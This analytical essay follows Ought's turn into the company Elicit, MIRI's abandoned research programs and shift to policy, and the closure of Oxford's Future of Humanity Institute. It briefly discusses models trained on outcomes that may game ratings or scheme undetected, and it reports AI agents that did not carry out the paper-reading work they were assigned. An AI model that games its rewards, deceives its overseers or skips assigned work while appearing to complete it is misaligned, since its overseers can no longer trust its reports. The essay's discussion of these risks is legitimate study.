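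Ought answered that it was developing a safer way to build AI. Developers usually train a model on its final results, but a model trained this way may learn to get good ratings without sharing its developers' aims, and they can't tell the difference from the ratings. Ought wanted to supervise the process instead, by building systems out of steps that people could understand and check. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, Elicit might ask whether the participants and the researchers knew who was getting the treatment. To answer the question about participants, it might ask whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention placebos, and finally whether a particular paragraph states that there was one. A small model can answer that last question, and a person can check the answer in seconds.

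Cale objected that the small models might themselves be misaligned and, together, very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Ought replied that smaller models are less likely to be scheming unnoticed, and that narrow tasks are easier to test. It conceded that it probably could not avoid training on final results altogether. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought's main statement of the argument, presents almost none of it as new and credits mainly Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. It also leaves open whether the most powerful systems will work this way.

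This answer connects Elicit to alignment, but it depends on the question that the 2020 experiment failed to settle. Supervising each step makes a system safer only if mistakes and deception show up in individual steps, and the judges of the movie reviews often missed flaws that lay between steps. Elicit was also an easier test than the experiment, in which an expert argued for a false claim about half the time, much as a deceptive AI system might. A scientific paper may be wrong, but its authors are not trying to fool Elicit's overseers.

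Ought knew that the product might pull it away from research. In the 2022 session, it said that the features users wanted most might teach it nothing about alignment, and that the best way to improve a product might simply be to use a larger model. It expected that a for-profit company would find it harder to choose well between product and research. Ought wrote in its plan that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product, but just over a year after the 2022 session, Elicit was a company with investors.

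### The sale

By then Elicit had become expensive for a charity to run. The table, in millions of dollars, comes from the filings on ProPublica.

| Year to the end of February | Income | Spending | Net assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.75 | 1.18 | 3.84 |
| 2021 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 4.43 |
| 2022 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 3.77 |
| 2023 | 5.06 | 3.12 | 5.71 |
| 2024 | 2.16 | 2.41 | 1.96 |

Ought's income for 2023 includes a $3.5 million contribution that it reversed or returned the following year, according to the tax return on Siviq, a site that publishes data on nonprofits. Without that contribution, Ought's reserves in February 2023 would have covered less than nine months of spending instead of almost two years. The return does not list the donor or the date of the reversal, which may have come after the decision to sell Elicit. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in the year Ought recorded the gift, but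 nothing in the return connects the fund to Ought. Even with the $3.5 million, a team that had doubled its spending in a year needed more money than alignment donors had usually given it.

A charity can't simply hand its assets to a company that its own founder will run, and Stuhlmüller had unusual control over Ought. He was its sole member, so only he could elect directors or vote on a sale of most of its assets. In May 2023 Ought changed its bylaws to give those powers to the board, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt became a director. Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as chief executive in August.

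Evans, Christiano and Cotton-Barratt then approved the sale of Ought's intellectual property to Elicit. According to Ought, none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and used an independent valuation. The board argued that the sale would let Elicit raise money and grow, and that it was financially prudent for Ought because of the shares it received.

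The announcement gave neither the price nor the size of Ought's stake. The tax return doesn't show them either, because the balance sheet for February 2024 is almost all cash and has no line for shares in Elicit. Ought would be nearly dormant, but the board said it might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors.

### Elicit as a company

Elicit began with $9 million from investors, led by the fund Fifty Years. It said its mission was the same as Ought's, to scale up good reasoning using machine learning. According to Latent Space, it was earning at a rate of $1 million a year within four months of launch. In February 2025 it announced another $22 million, in a round that valued the company at $100 million. Each percent of the company that Ought held would then have been worth roughly $1 million on paper. More than 400,000 researchers were using the product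 each month, up from about 1,500 when Ought published its plan in 2022.

By October 2026 customers could use Elicit to search 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, automate reports and systematic reviews, and have a research agent produce tables, figures and slides. They could also share projects (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026, *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*) or have the agent update its findings every day or week (Annamalai, 2026, *Introducing Routines*). Elicit's customers included seven of the twenty largest life sciences companies, which used it for tasks such as ranking possible drug targets and justifying a drug's price to regulators and insurers.

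The company has also kept writing about safety, though less often. In October 2023 Elicit said it aimed to improve safety by helping people reason well about important decisions and by showing AI companies that it is practical to build systems from steps people can check. Elicit's *Against RL* (2025) called reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, at best an intermediate step toward safe superintelligent systems. Only about three of the roughly forty posts Elicit published between September 2023 and July 2026 are plainly about AI safety, and *Against RL* was the last of them. Most of the others announce features or describe the company's engineering.

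AI development has also gone against Ought's bet. The leading companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, mostly by rewarding results, and Elicit uses those models. In *Radically Better Reasoning* (2026), an interview with both founders on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller described asking several AI agents to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a cancer drug. When his team asked how many papers the agents had read, agents answered that they had not done what they were told. He takes this as evidence that models trained on results still can't be trusted to follow a process.

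Elicit's solution is its own programming language. A model uses it to write a procedure, such as screening every paper and extracting data from each, and Elicit's software then runs the procedure exactly as written. Byun said this guarantees that the 9,999th document gets the same treatment as the fifth. The language may be very useful to a drug company, but it does less for safety than Ought's original proposal. In 2022, Ought argued for its approach partly on the grounds that it would use small models with little room to hide anything. Each step may now use a large model trained in the way Ought had warned against. A customer can be sure that the model took each step but can't tell why it gave a particular answer. Stuhlmüller now considers it an open question to what extent checking the process is better than checking the results.

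Elicit hoped to influence AI companies by example, and it may have done so. Stuhlmüller mentioned that Anthropic had released a feature with similar properties, though he had not followed it closely. But companies have commercial reasons to want agents that do what they are told, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Elicit's influence.

Ought shows no sign of having resumed work. In January 2026, the newest entry on its list of updates was still the announcement of the sale. Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc* lists it as a registered charity with a tax return for 2025, so the legal entity still exists. The listing still describes Ought as building Elicit, which it stopped doing in 2023.

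### Did Elicit rescue the idea or replace it?

Ought changed course soon after a disappointing experiment, but the poor results probably affected the timing of that change more than its direction. The experiment didn't show that the idea of factored cognition was wrong, and Stuhlmüller had wanted to build reasoning tools before Ought existed. Ought might well have built a product even if the judges had done much better.

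Stuhlmüller says the work continued. He told Latent Space in 2024 that the approach was in many ways still the same, and that Ought would have run its early experiments on models instead of people if good enough models had existed. Elicit does still break research into steps, so his account fits the method. It is less convincing about the research, because Ought had asked whether people who each see a small part of an argument can catch a system that is wrong or deceptive, and selling literature reviews doesn't answer that. In May 2026, Elicit reported 96% accuracy at extracting data across 994 published medical reviews. That is evidence of a good product, but it doesn't show whether the accuracy came from dividing the work into steps or just from better models.

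Elicit is still pursuing the mission Ought described to Open Philanthropy in 2018, to use machine learning to help people think, and it reaches far more people than the experiments did. But Open Philanthropy supported Ought because its research seemed relevant to alignment, and that research stopped, so the harshest interpretation is that a product replaced the mission. Ought spent about $3 million up to February 2021, shortly after it decided to build a product, and about $7 million over the next three years. Most of its spending therefore came after the experiments had ended, and donations covered most of it. Donors who accepted the argument for supervising processes may think this money was well spent. Those who wanted to know whether factored cognition works got one inconclusive experiment and some smaller ones before it.

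Ought's directors left it dormant rather than look for new reasons to keep it going. In February 2024 it still had almost $2 million, enough for about twenty months of work at its 2020 rate of spending. The experiments would also have been cheaper to repeat by then, because language models could have played many of the judges. Two of the three directors had reasons to want factored cognition to succeed, since Christiano had helped to invent it and Evans had worked on the 2020 experiment. The directors may have left Ought dormant because they no longer thought the experiments were worth repeating, or because the people who could have run them were working at Elicit.

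## How did MIRI survive the end of two research programs?

Ought's directors stopped work with almost $2 million in the bank. MIRI's leaders gave up on their main research program in 2020 and on an older one in 2024, but kept the organization open both times.

MIRI was used to changing course. MIRI (2024) recounted in a strategy update that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organization in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about threats to human survival. Research on agent foundations became its main work only in 2013.

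### What the two programs were trying to do

MIRI's mathematicians wanted to know what good reasoning would mean for an agent that, like a real AI system, is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. Such an agent may have to predict its own behavior, and it may be able to rewrite its own code. The usual mathematical model of a rational agent instead puts it outside its world, like a chess player at a board, with a fixed list of moves that it can in principle think through completely. One question the mathematicians studied was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved, and their theory of logical induction gives a partial answer. Another was when an agent that can modify itself, or build a more capable successor, will preserve the properties that made it safe.

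None of this is a method for building a safe system. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you add eight to it, but a student today need not be, because later mathematicians found the right concepts and passed them on. Soares hoped to do the same for ideas like "optimization" before anyone built an AI system powerful enough to make the confusion dangerous.

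The second program began in 2017. Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its results. Nobody designs what ends up inside the network, and MIRI thought systems made this way would be too opaque to align. So it looked for a different basis for AI that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but that people could understand. Speed did not matter much, and Soares warned that the new methods would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. The researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

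The new program also appealed to MIRI because it was easier to staff. Progress in agent foundations had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician, while good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. MIRI's recent fundraising had gone well, so it could afford to hire them. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported three new research staff, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

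Outsiders know little more than this, because in 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research private by default. It worried that an insight into optimization might also help people build dangerous AI sooner. Its researchers had found that they thought more freely when nobody expected them to publish. Soares predicted substantial drawbacks: MIRI would find it harder to recruit, it would get less useful criticism, and donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money.

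He was confident all the same. He wrote that none of the people involved expected the research to end soon, and that some hoped it might eventually lead to a way to tackle every basic problem in alignment. He also ruled out public outreach, saying that plenty of others were doing it and MIRI was better at research.

### The 2017 program ends

In December 2019, MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

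Soares could not tell why. MIRI might have carried out a good idea badly, in which case another team ought to try it. The subject might have been too hard for three years' work, though the same people might have managed it in fifteen. Or the underlying theory might be wrong, in which case nobody should put more time or money into it.

He could stop without knowing which it was. He argued that alignment researchers are working to a deadline, so a project that moves too slowly is worth abandoning even if it would eventually succeed. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might rescue the program by finding out what they had done wrong. But a rescue would take time from the search for a better plan.

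The pandemic may have hastened MIRI's decision to move away from its 2017 program. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its work out of Berkeley to more rural places, where groups of researchers lived and worked together. Many of them felt they were testing ideas faster and changing direction more readily there, and MIRI called the move away from the 2017 program the biggest such change.

MIRI's staff was at its largest that year. Some of the program's researchers left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to save parts of the program or went on to different experiments.

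Ought's experiment on movie reviews was inconclusive, but anyone can read what the judges saw and where they went wrong. MIRI has published no comparable account of the 2017 program. In 2018 Soares compared MIRI's private research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. MIRI gave up before it could put its own ideas into equations, so a researcher who has a similar idea today cannot find out which versions of it MIRI tried. The secrecy is also hard to undo after a failure like this one, because Soares thought the theory might still be right. If he had known it was wrong, he could probably have published the details without much risk.

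A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, later commented under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum that a large, speculative research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee may have meant the last stage of the 2017 program or a separate, later attempt.

### Two years without a main plan

Abandoning slow work because of a deadline makes sense only if something faster replaces it, and MIRI had nothing ready. In December 2020 it named some possibilities, which did not include closing. It might host several different approaches, commit to a completely new one after a period of exploration, or carry ideas from the 2017 program into later plans.

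None of these became MIRI's main work. When someone on a forum asked during this period for MIRI's plan for solving alignment, an employee replied that it did not currently have one. MIRI's leaders had found no idea that gave them significant hope, and promised to put everything into one if they did. They saw a tiny scrap of hope in several other ideas and were willing to help fund that work, at MIRI or elsewhere.

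Meanwhile the staff continued both research programs on a smaller scale. The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, but MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI also helped set up an office for other safety groups, including Redwood Research. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote at length about why they thought the world was in trouble, in essays such as Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and in published conversations with researchers who disagreed.

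MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, its highest and lowest annual figures from 2019 to 2023. In 2021 and 2022 combined, it spent at least $10.8 million, roughly what Ought spent in all its years of operation.

It could afford this because two gifts arrived five months after Soares's statement. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $15.6 million, and Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the larger gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compared this schedule to a multi-year grant, but MIRI mentioned no condition except the timing, so the donor apparently could not stop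 the payments if the search for a new plan went badly.

MIRI told donors in 2020 that it would not hold a formal fundraiser until it had firmer plans. That was considerate, but it also meant that for several years its leaders did not have to persuade anyone that the organization should continue.

### From research to public communication

The new plan came out of the writing rather than the research. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's leaders had not expected the public or policymakers to take the danger so seriously. The release of GPT-4 also made some of them think there was less time left.

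In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive and former chief operating officer, published its new strategy. MIRI would try to bring about an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and would explain the case for one to as many people as possible. If governments were not ready for an agreement, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development later. Research was its third priority. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

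Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI was best at research. Regulators and government scientists lacked good technical arguments about the risks and sound ways to measure them, and she thought MIRI was unusually well placed to supply both. She had less faith in philosophical arguments aimed at the public. In 2018, Soares had said much the same about MIRI's strengths.

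MIRI can fairly reply that public interest in AI risk had changed a great deal since then. It is less clear that an old research institute was the right organization for the new work. Bourgon acknowledged that MIRI's status as a charity limits what it may do to influence legislation, so it has to leave some advocacy to organizations with a different legal form. Someone founding a group in 2023 to campaign for a halt would probably have thought harder about which legal form to choose.

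### The Agent Foundations team leaves

Bourgon's strategy said that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, also said that MIRI was still supporting several technical programs. By the end of June, the Agent Foundations team was no longer at MIRI.

MIRI announced that the team would be "parting ways" with it to continue as independent researchers. It said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic as AI advanced about this kind of work producing significant results in time. About a month later, Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy and that he was out of a job.

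The two accounts agree on most of the facts. MIRI's own explanation makes clear that senior leaders considered the options and made the decision, although its phrase suggests a mutual separation. Demski's word describes the team's position more accurately, though MIRI praised the team's work and did not claim that its members had done badly.

MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations while they could still afford the work, so money did not force the decision. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes the decline of agent foundations partly to donors who found it too abstract, but at MIRI forecasts mattered more. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, was nine years away, and the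 team had already been working for about a decade.

MIRI's leaders considered asking the team to work on something else. They also considered fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity holds the money and employs the staff of a project that isn't its own legal entity. The team would have run itself while legally part of MIRI, with money reserved for its work, as the forecasting group AI Impacts did. MIRI has not publicly explained why it rejected this option.

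Some readers thought the rejection was strange. They argued that the point of halting AI development is to use the extra time, and that slow theoretical work would benefit from it more than almost anything else. If MIRI believed in its plan, they said, it should have wanted agent foundations to be in good shape when the halt came.

Soares and Yudkowsky think that humans at their present level of intelligence should not try to align superhuman AI at all. They think humans should first find ways to make people smarter, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and then leave the problem to those smarter people. A MIRI employee explained more simply in the discussion of the announcement that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The employee was glad that the work existed and expected MIRI to sponsor other alignment research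 in future.

The separation had defenders outside MIRI too. One person drafted an open letter against it but changed his mind after talking to the team. He thought an independent group could raise money and choose its research freely, which would be healthier than staying in an organization that had given up on the subject. Donors who disliked MIRI's politics might also be more willing to support the research once it was separate.

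### Where the researchers went

That institution did not come together as its supporters had hoped. They set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for a grant on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. The researchers mostly had to apply for money individually.

Discussions about the team's future took up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024, and afterwards he had to spend time applying for grants and jobs. He also opened a Patreon account to collect small monthly pledges from the public. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on with roughly the same work, so he did.

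It worked out reasonably well for him. His *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, reports that grants and donations had funded his research for 2025 and would cover 2026, and that he was seeking funding for 2027 on Manifund, a site for funding individual projects. He had taken on four mentees, two of whom became his co-authors, and had finished two papers on when an agent can trust a modified version of itself, a problem he had worked on at MIRI.

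Demski also now avoids working in secret where he can. His years at MIRI left him burned out on secretive research, because it was never clear how a private discovery would help anyone. He also suspects that secrecy slows research down, since nobody outside can correct it. In 2018, Soares had expected secrecy to speed research up. Demski's view is only one person's impression, but the 2017 program is consistent with it.

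Agent foundations research therefore continued after MIRI dropped it, but on a smaller scale and with less security. The field lost some of Demski's time and whatever the team gained by working together. This suggests that organizations can drop a program they no longer believe in without ending the research, provided that someone else is willing to pay a few salaries.

### Who paid for the new strategy

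MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser for its new plans until almost two years after announcing them. It had intended to hold one in 2024, but called it off because its spending had been low and its investments had risen with the stock market (MIRI, 2024). It still invited donations and asked donors what they thought, because it did not know how many of the people who had funded alignment research in 2019 would fund communications and policy. If too few did, it would have to change its plans drastically.

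By December 2025, MIRI expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left (MIRI, 2025). With a budget of about $8 million for 2026, that $10 million would have lasted fifteen months. MIRI aims to keep two years' costs in reserve, so it set a target of $6 million for its first fundraiser since 2019.

By then, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's governance team had drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI budgeted about $2.3 million for research in 2026, most of it now on governance, although it still did a small amount of technical alignment work.

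The campaign raised $3.4 million, 57% of its target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a regular donor to AI safety groups, added $1.6 million in matching money. Then an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI says the new money roughly tripled its reserves.

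The table sets the main gifts of these years beside what MIRI was doing when it received them.

| When | Donor | Amount | MIRI's main work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million | The 2017 program |
| May 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6 million | Looking for a new plan |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors and a matching grant | $3.4 million | Communications and policy |
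| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | Communications and policy |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | Communications and policy |

MIRI received more in a single month of 2021, when it had no leading plan, than it received for its new strategy in the winter of 2025–26. The 2021 gifts totaled $20 million, and at the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million left. If it had spent the same amounts without those gifts, it would have run out of money before then unless someone else had funded it.

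MIRI survived partly because of lucky timing. Both 2021 donors held large sums in cryptocurrency, and MIRI has noticed that such donors give more in boom years. One of its programs failed in the winter before a boom, which left MIRI much better placed than if the program had failed in the winter before a crash.

The recent gifts are better evidence that donors support MIRI's current work, because the donors could see that work before they gave. How independent their judgment was depends on who they were. In the December campaign, 195 new donors gave about $700,000, which was 38% of the $1.8 million raised in that campaign and 4% of the $16.3 million MIRI raised that winter.

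Moskovitz's fortune had already helped pay for MIRI's research in 2020, because most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away was his. But giving directly to a campaign for a halt to AI development is a different decision from funding mathematicians, and he could easily have declined. His gift therefore counts for more than a routine renewal would, but less than a $10 million gift from someone who had never supported MIRI would.

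### Was it the reserves or the mission?

A critic could argue that MIRI survived because of its savings. If reserves keep an organization open regardless of its results, one would expect it to keep paying salaries after its main idea failed, ask donors for money only when it had to, and never consider closing. One would also expect its leaders to conclude that the most important remaining task was one they were already good at.

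MIRI spent more than $10 million in two years without a leading plan. It put off a fundraiser until its reserves were about to fall well below its two-year target. No public account of its options mentions closing or giving the reserves away. MIRI concluded that the world most needed someone to explain the dangers of AI, which Yudkowsky had already been doing in essays for two decades.

MIRI's defenders would say that its mission never changed. Bourgon describes that mission as making sure that the long-term future goes well, and in particular that humanity survives the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Research was one way to pursue it. If so, we would expect MIRI to cut programs it no longer believed in even when it could afford them, to accept losing good people, and to hire others with different skills.

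MIRI publicly declared its largest program a failure, though no donor had demanded it. It let the Agent Foundations team go while it still had two years of funding, although keeping a respected group of mathematicians would have been easier and probably popular with its old supporters. It then built communications and governance teams largely from new hires. A group that only wanted a justification for staying open would have had little reason to do any of this.

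The critic's version fits 2021 and 2022 better, while the defenders' version fits the years since. But the defenders rely on a mission so broad that it could justify almost anything, even MIRI's original attempt to build superhuman AI as fast as possible. "Goal succession" isn't quite the right term for the change, since MIRI says its goal has stayed the same. Still, donors can't use a goal to decide when an organization should stop if no result could count against that goal.

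MIRI also cannot rely much on the usual argument for keeping an organization together, that a team which works well is hard to replace, because the researchers who had worked together longest left. The employee who called the earlier research push a good bet described MIRI as nearly a ship of Theseus, the ship in the old puzzle whose planks are replaced one at a time. MIRI kept its leaders, name, money and view of the danger from AI.

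Much of MIRI's reputation would have followed Yudkowsky and Soares to any employer, and they could have written their book without MIRI. But MIRI's money mattered, because the book has cost far more to produce and promote than it has earned. A new organization would have had to find donors willing to take that loss before the book had any readers, and to recruit people to draft treaties and brief legislators. If the book and the treaty work turn out to be important, the reserves that carried MIRI through two unproductive years will look like a good investment.

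It is too early to know. MIRI says members of Congress have told it that the book influenced their thinking. This is encouraging, but the report comes from MIRI and the influence is hard to measure. In the discussion of the 2025 campaign, one reader asked for a list of past projects and their costs, including failed ones, so donors could judge what the next ones might be worth. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI publishes some of this in some years but wants to keep the freedom to try many strange things without justifying each one. The employee added that people who want to buy a specific, known product should send less of their money to MIRI.

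## Why did the Future of Humanity Institute close?

MIRI's leaders could choose what to do when their research programs failed because they ran an independent charity with cash reserves. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also had money, but it was part of Oxford University, which had the final say over its future. FHI's research had not failed when the university closed the institute in April 2024, and FHI had never managed to spend much of its largest grant.

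The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study questions about humanity's long-term future that few academics were working on, such as what might cause human extinction. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, had given Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of the gift paid for a few people for three years, though FHI lasted nineteen years. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, stayed until the end and wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). According to the report, FHI grew from a director and three paid researchers to about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

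Technical AI safety was one of many subjects at FHI, but the institute took it up early. It hired two researchers to work on it in 2011 and 2012. One of them, Stuart Armstrong, later co-wrote a paper on AI agents that people can safely interrupt. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) began as the AI chapter of a book about threats to human survival. Jan Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, spent time at FHI. So did Owain Evans, an alignment researcher who helped create a test of AI truthfulness that major developers still use.

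FHI's rationale was that researchers needed a place to work on neglected questions without the usual academic pressures, and no single result could have refuted that. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, said a good part of its research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She thought FHI was wrong to treat AI, disease and climate change as separate risks instead of studying the institutions that produce all of them. But there is no sign that Oxford closed FHI over criticism like this. Within four months, the university announced a new AI lab in the same faculty, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI's future, so the subject was probably not the problem.

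### How FHI ended its own projects

FHI's first main subject was the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities. The European Union funded a project on cognitive enhancement from 2006 to 2008, and FHI produced papers, reports and books on the subject. By 2010 academics and the public were still very interested, but FHI's researchers had come to think that enhancement would matter much less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Most moved on, though Sandberg and some others kept working on it.

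Unlike Ought and MIRI, which gave up research that had disappointed them, FHI gave up its work on human enhancement while it was going well, because another subject seemed more important. Few organizations do that willingly. The change was probably easier because the European grant had run out and nothing in FHI's name or purpose depended on enhancement.

According to Sandberg, FHI usually looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted good people to it and let it go once others could carry it on. From 2013 to 2016, for example, the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers' reliance on the same few catastrophe models could endanger the whole industry. The work was useful but did not fit FHI well, so another collaboration at Oxford took it over. Sandberg's description is a flattering one by an insider, and some of the projects ended at about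 the same time as their funding. Still, FHI had more practice at ending projects than most research groups.

FHI could also change its staff easily. Sandberg writes that firing people at Oxford was practically impossible, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and let most of them run out. He guesses that about 30% of hires were offered an extension. This let Bostrom risk hiring unusual people, though the short contracts presumably put off established academics who would have had to give up permanent jobs.

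The same contracts made FHI fragile. Suppose an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts, extends 30% of those contracts and cannot hire anyone new. After three years it has 12 people left without having fired anyone.

### From the hiring freeze to the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, stopped it from hiring and raising money. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the hiring freeze began late that year and shocked the staff. But Ough learned that when staff listed possible threats to FHI in a shared document in 2019, many had suggested administrative obstacles, including a hiring freeze. The faculty occasionally relaxed the freeze after negotiation, but never enough for FHI to replace the people who left.

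The restrictions also blocked work that donors were willing to fund. Jan Kulveit had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave and wanted to extend it to warn countries about a second. A donor offered a grant, but the expansion never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the project needed outside software engineers.

FHI became much smaller in 2021, when its largest team left Oxford to become an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to start the team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI. METR left ARC in a similar way two years later, but METR described its time at ARC as incubation, while Sandberg says the governance team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The governance team was thriving and has continued to do well,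 so its departure was not a sign that its research direction had failed.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built FHI's program for young researchers and later joined Ought's board, resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. By then FHI had no more staff than in 2017, and the faculty replaced Singh with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. Later that year the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX damaged the reputation of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and that several people at FHI had helped start.

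In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had written in 1996, in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He published the email himself with an apology, which some of his colleagues found insensitive. Oxford suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work.

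Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, heard in March 2024 that FHI was closing, when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on April 16.

### Explanations for the closure

In its closure notice, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blames "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg calls them "a gradual suffocation" and reports that staff invented a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes Bostrom complaining of a "pressure to conform".

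Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In a statement to Ough, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for research and decided to close FHI after doing so. It also praised FHI's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. According to Bostrom, the university said privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. The faculty's chair declined to talk to Ough, so most of what is public about the dispute comes from FHI's side.

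Some of the harshest criticism of FHI comes from that side too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed its administration before helping to start a similar institute at Cambridge, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought FHI's poor handling of its relations with the faculty was probably the biggest single reason for what happened, but that Oxford had also behaved badly at times. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and traveled without filing risk assessments. They once bought a guest a SIM card and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill.

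In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought that it was well meant but that it set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg concedes much of the same in his report, more politely. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford and did not set up a proper structure as it grew.

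FHI's growing wealth explains some of this. The table lists its main sources of money.

| Source | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, set up with Martin's gift | 2006–14 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin | 2013–16 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.8 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
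| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Early on, FHI had little money and had to fit in. Its hiring panels included philosophers from outside the institute, and it did some of its research to satisfy funders or other academics. In less than two years it produced 40 journal papers. By 2018 it had received the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, with few conditions attached, and could work on whatever it thought important. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Because of its donors, FHI no longer had to impress philosophers, but the faculty's administrators still had to process every job and grant.

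FHI eventually became larger than the faculty that housed it, which makes Oxford's explanation more plausible than it first sounds. Sandberg himself attributes part of the unspent grant to the faculty's limited capacity for hiring. But money can usually fix a shortage of administrators, and FHI had money. A faculty that valued the institute more, or a director who put more effort into relations with the faculty, would probably have solved this problem.

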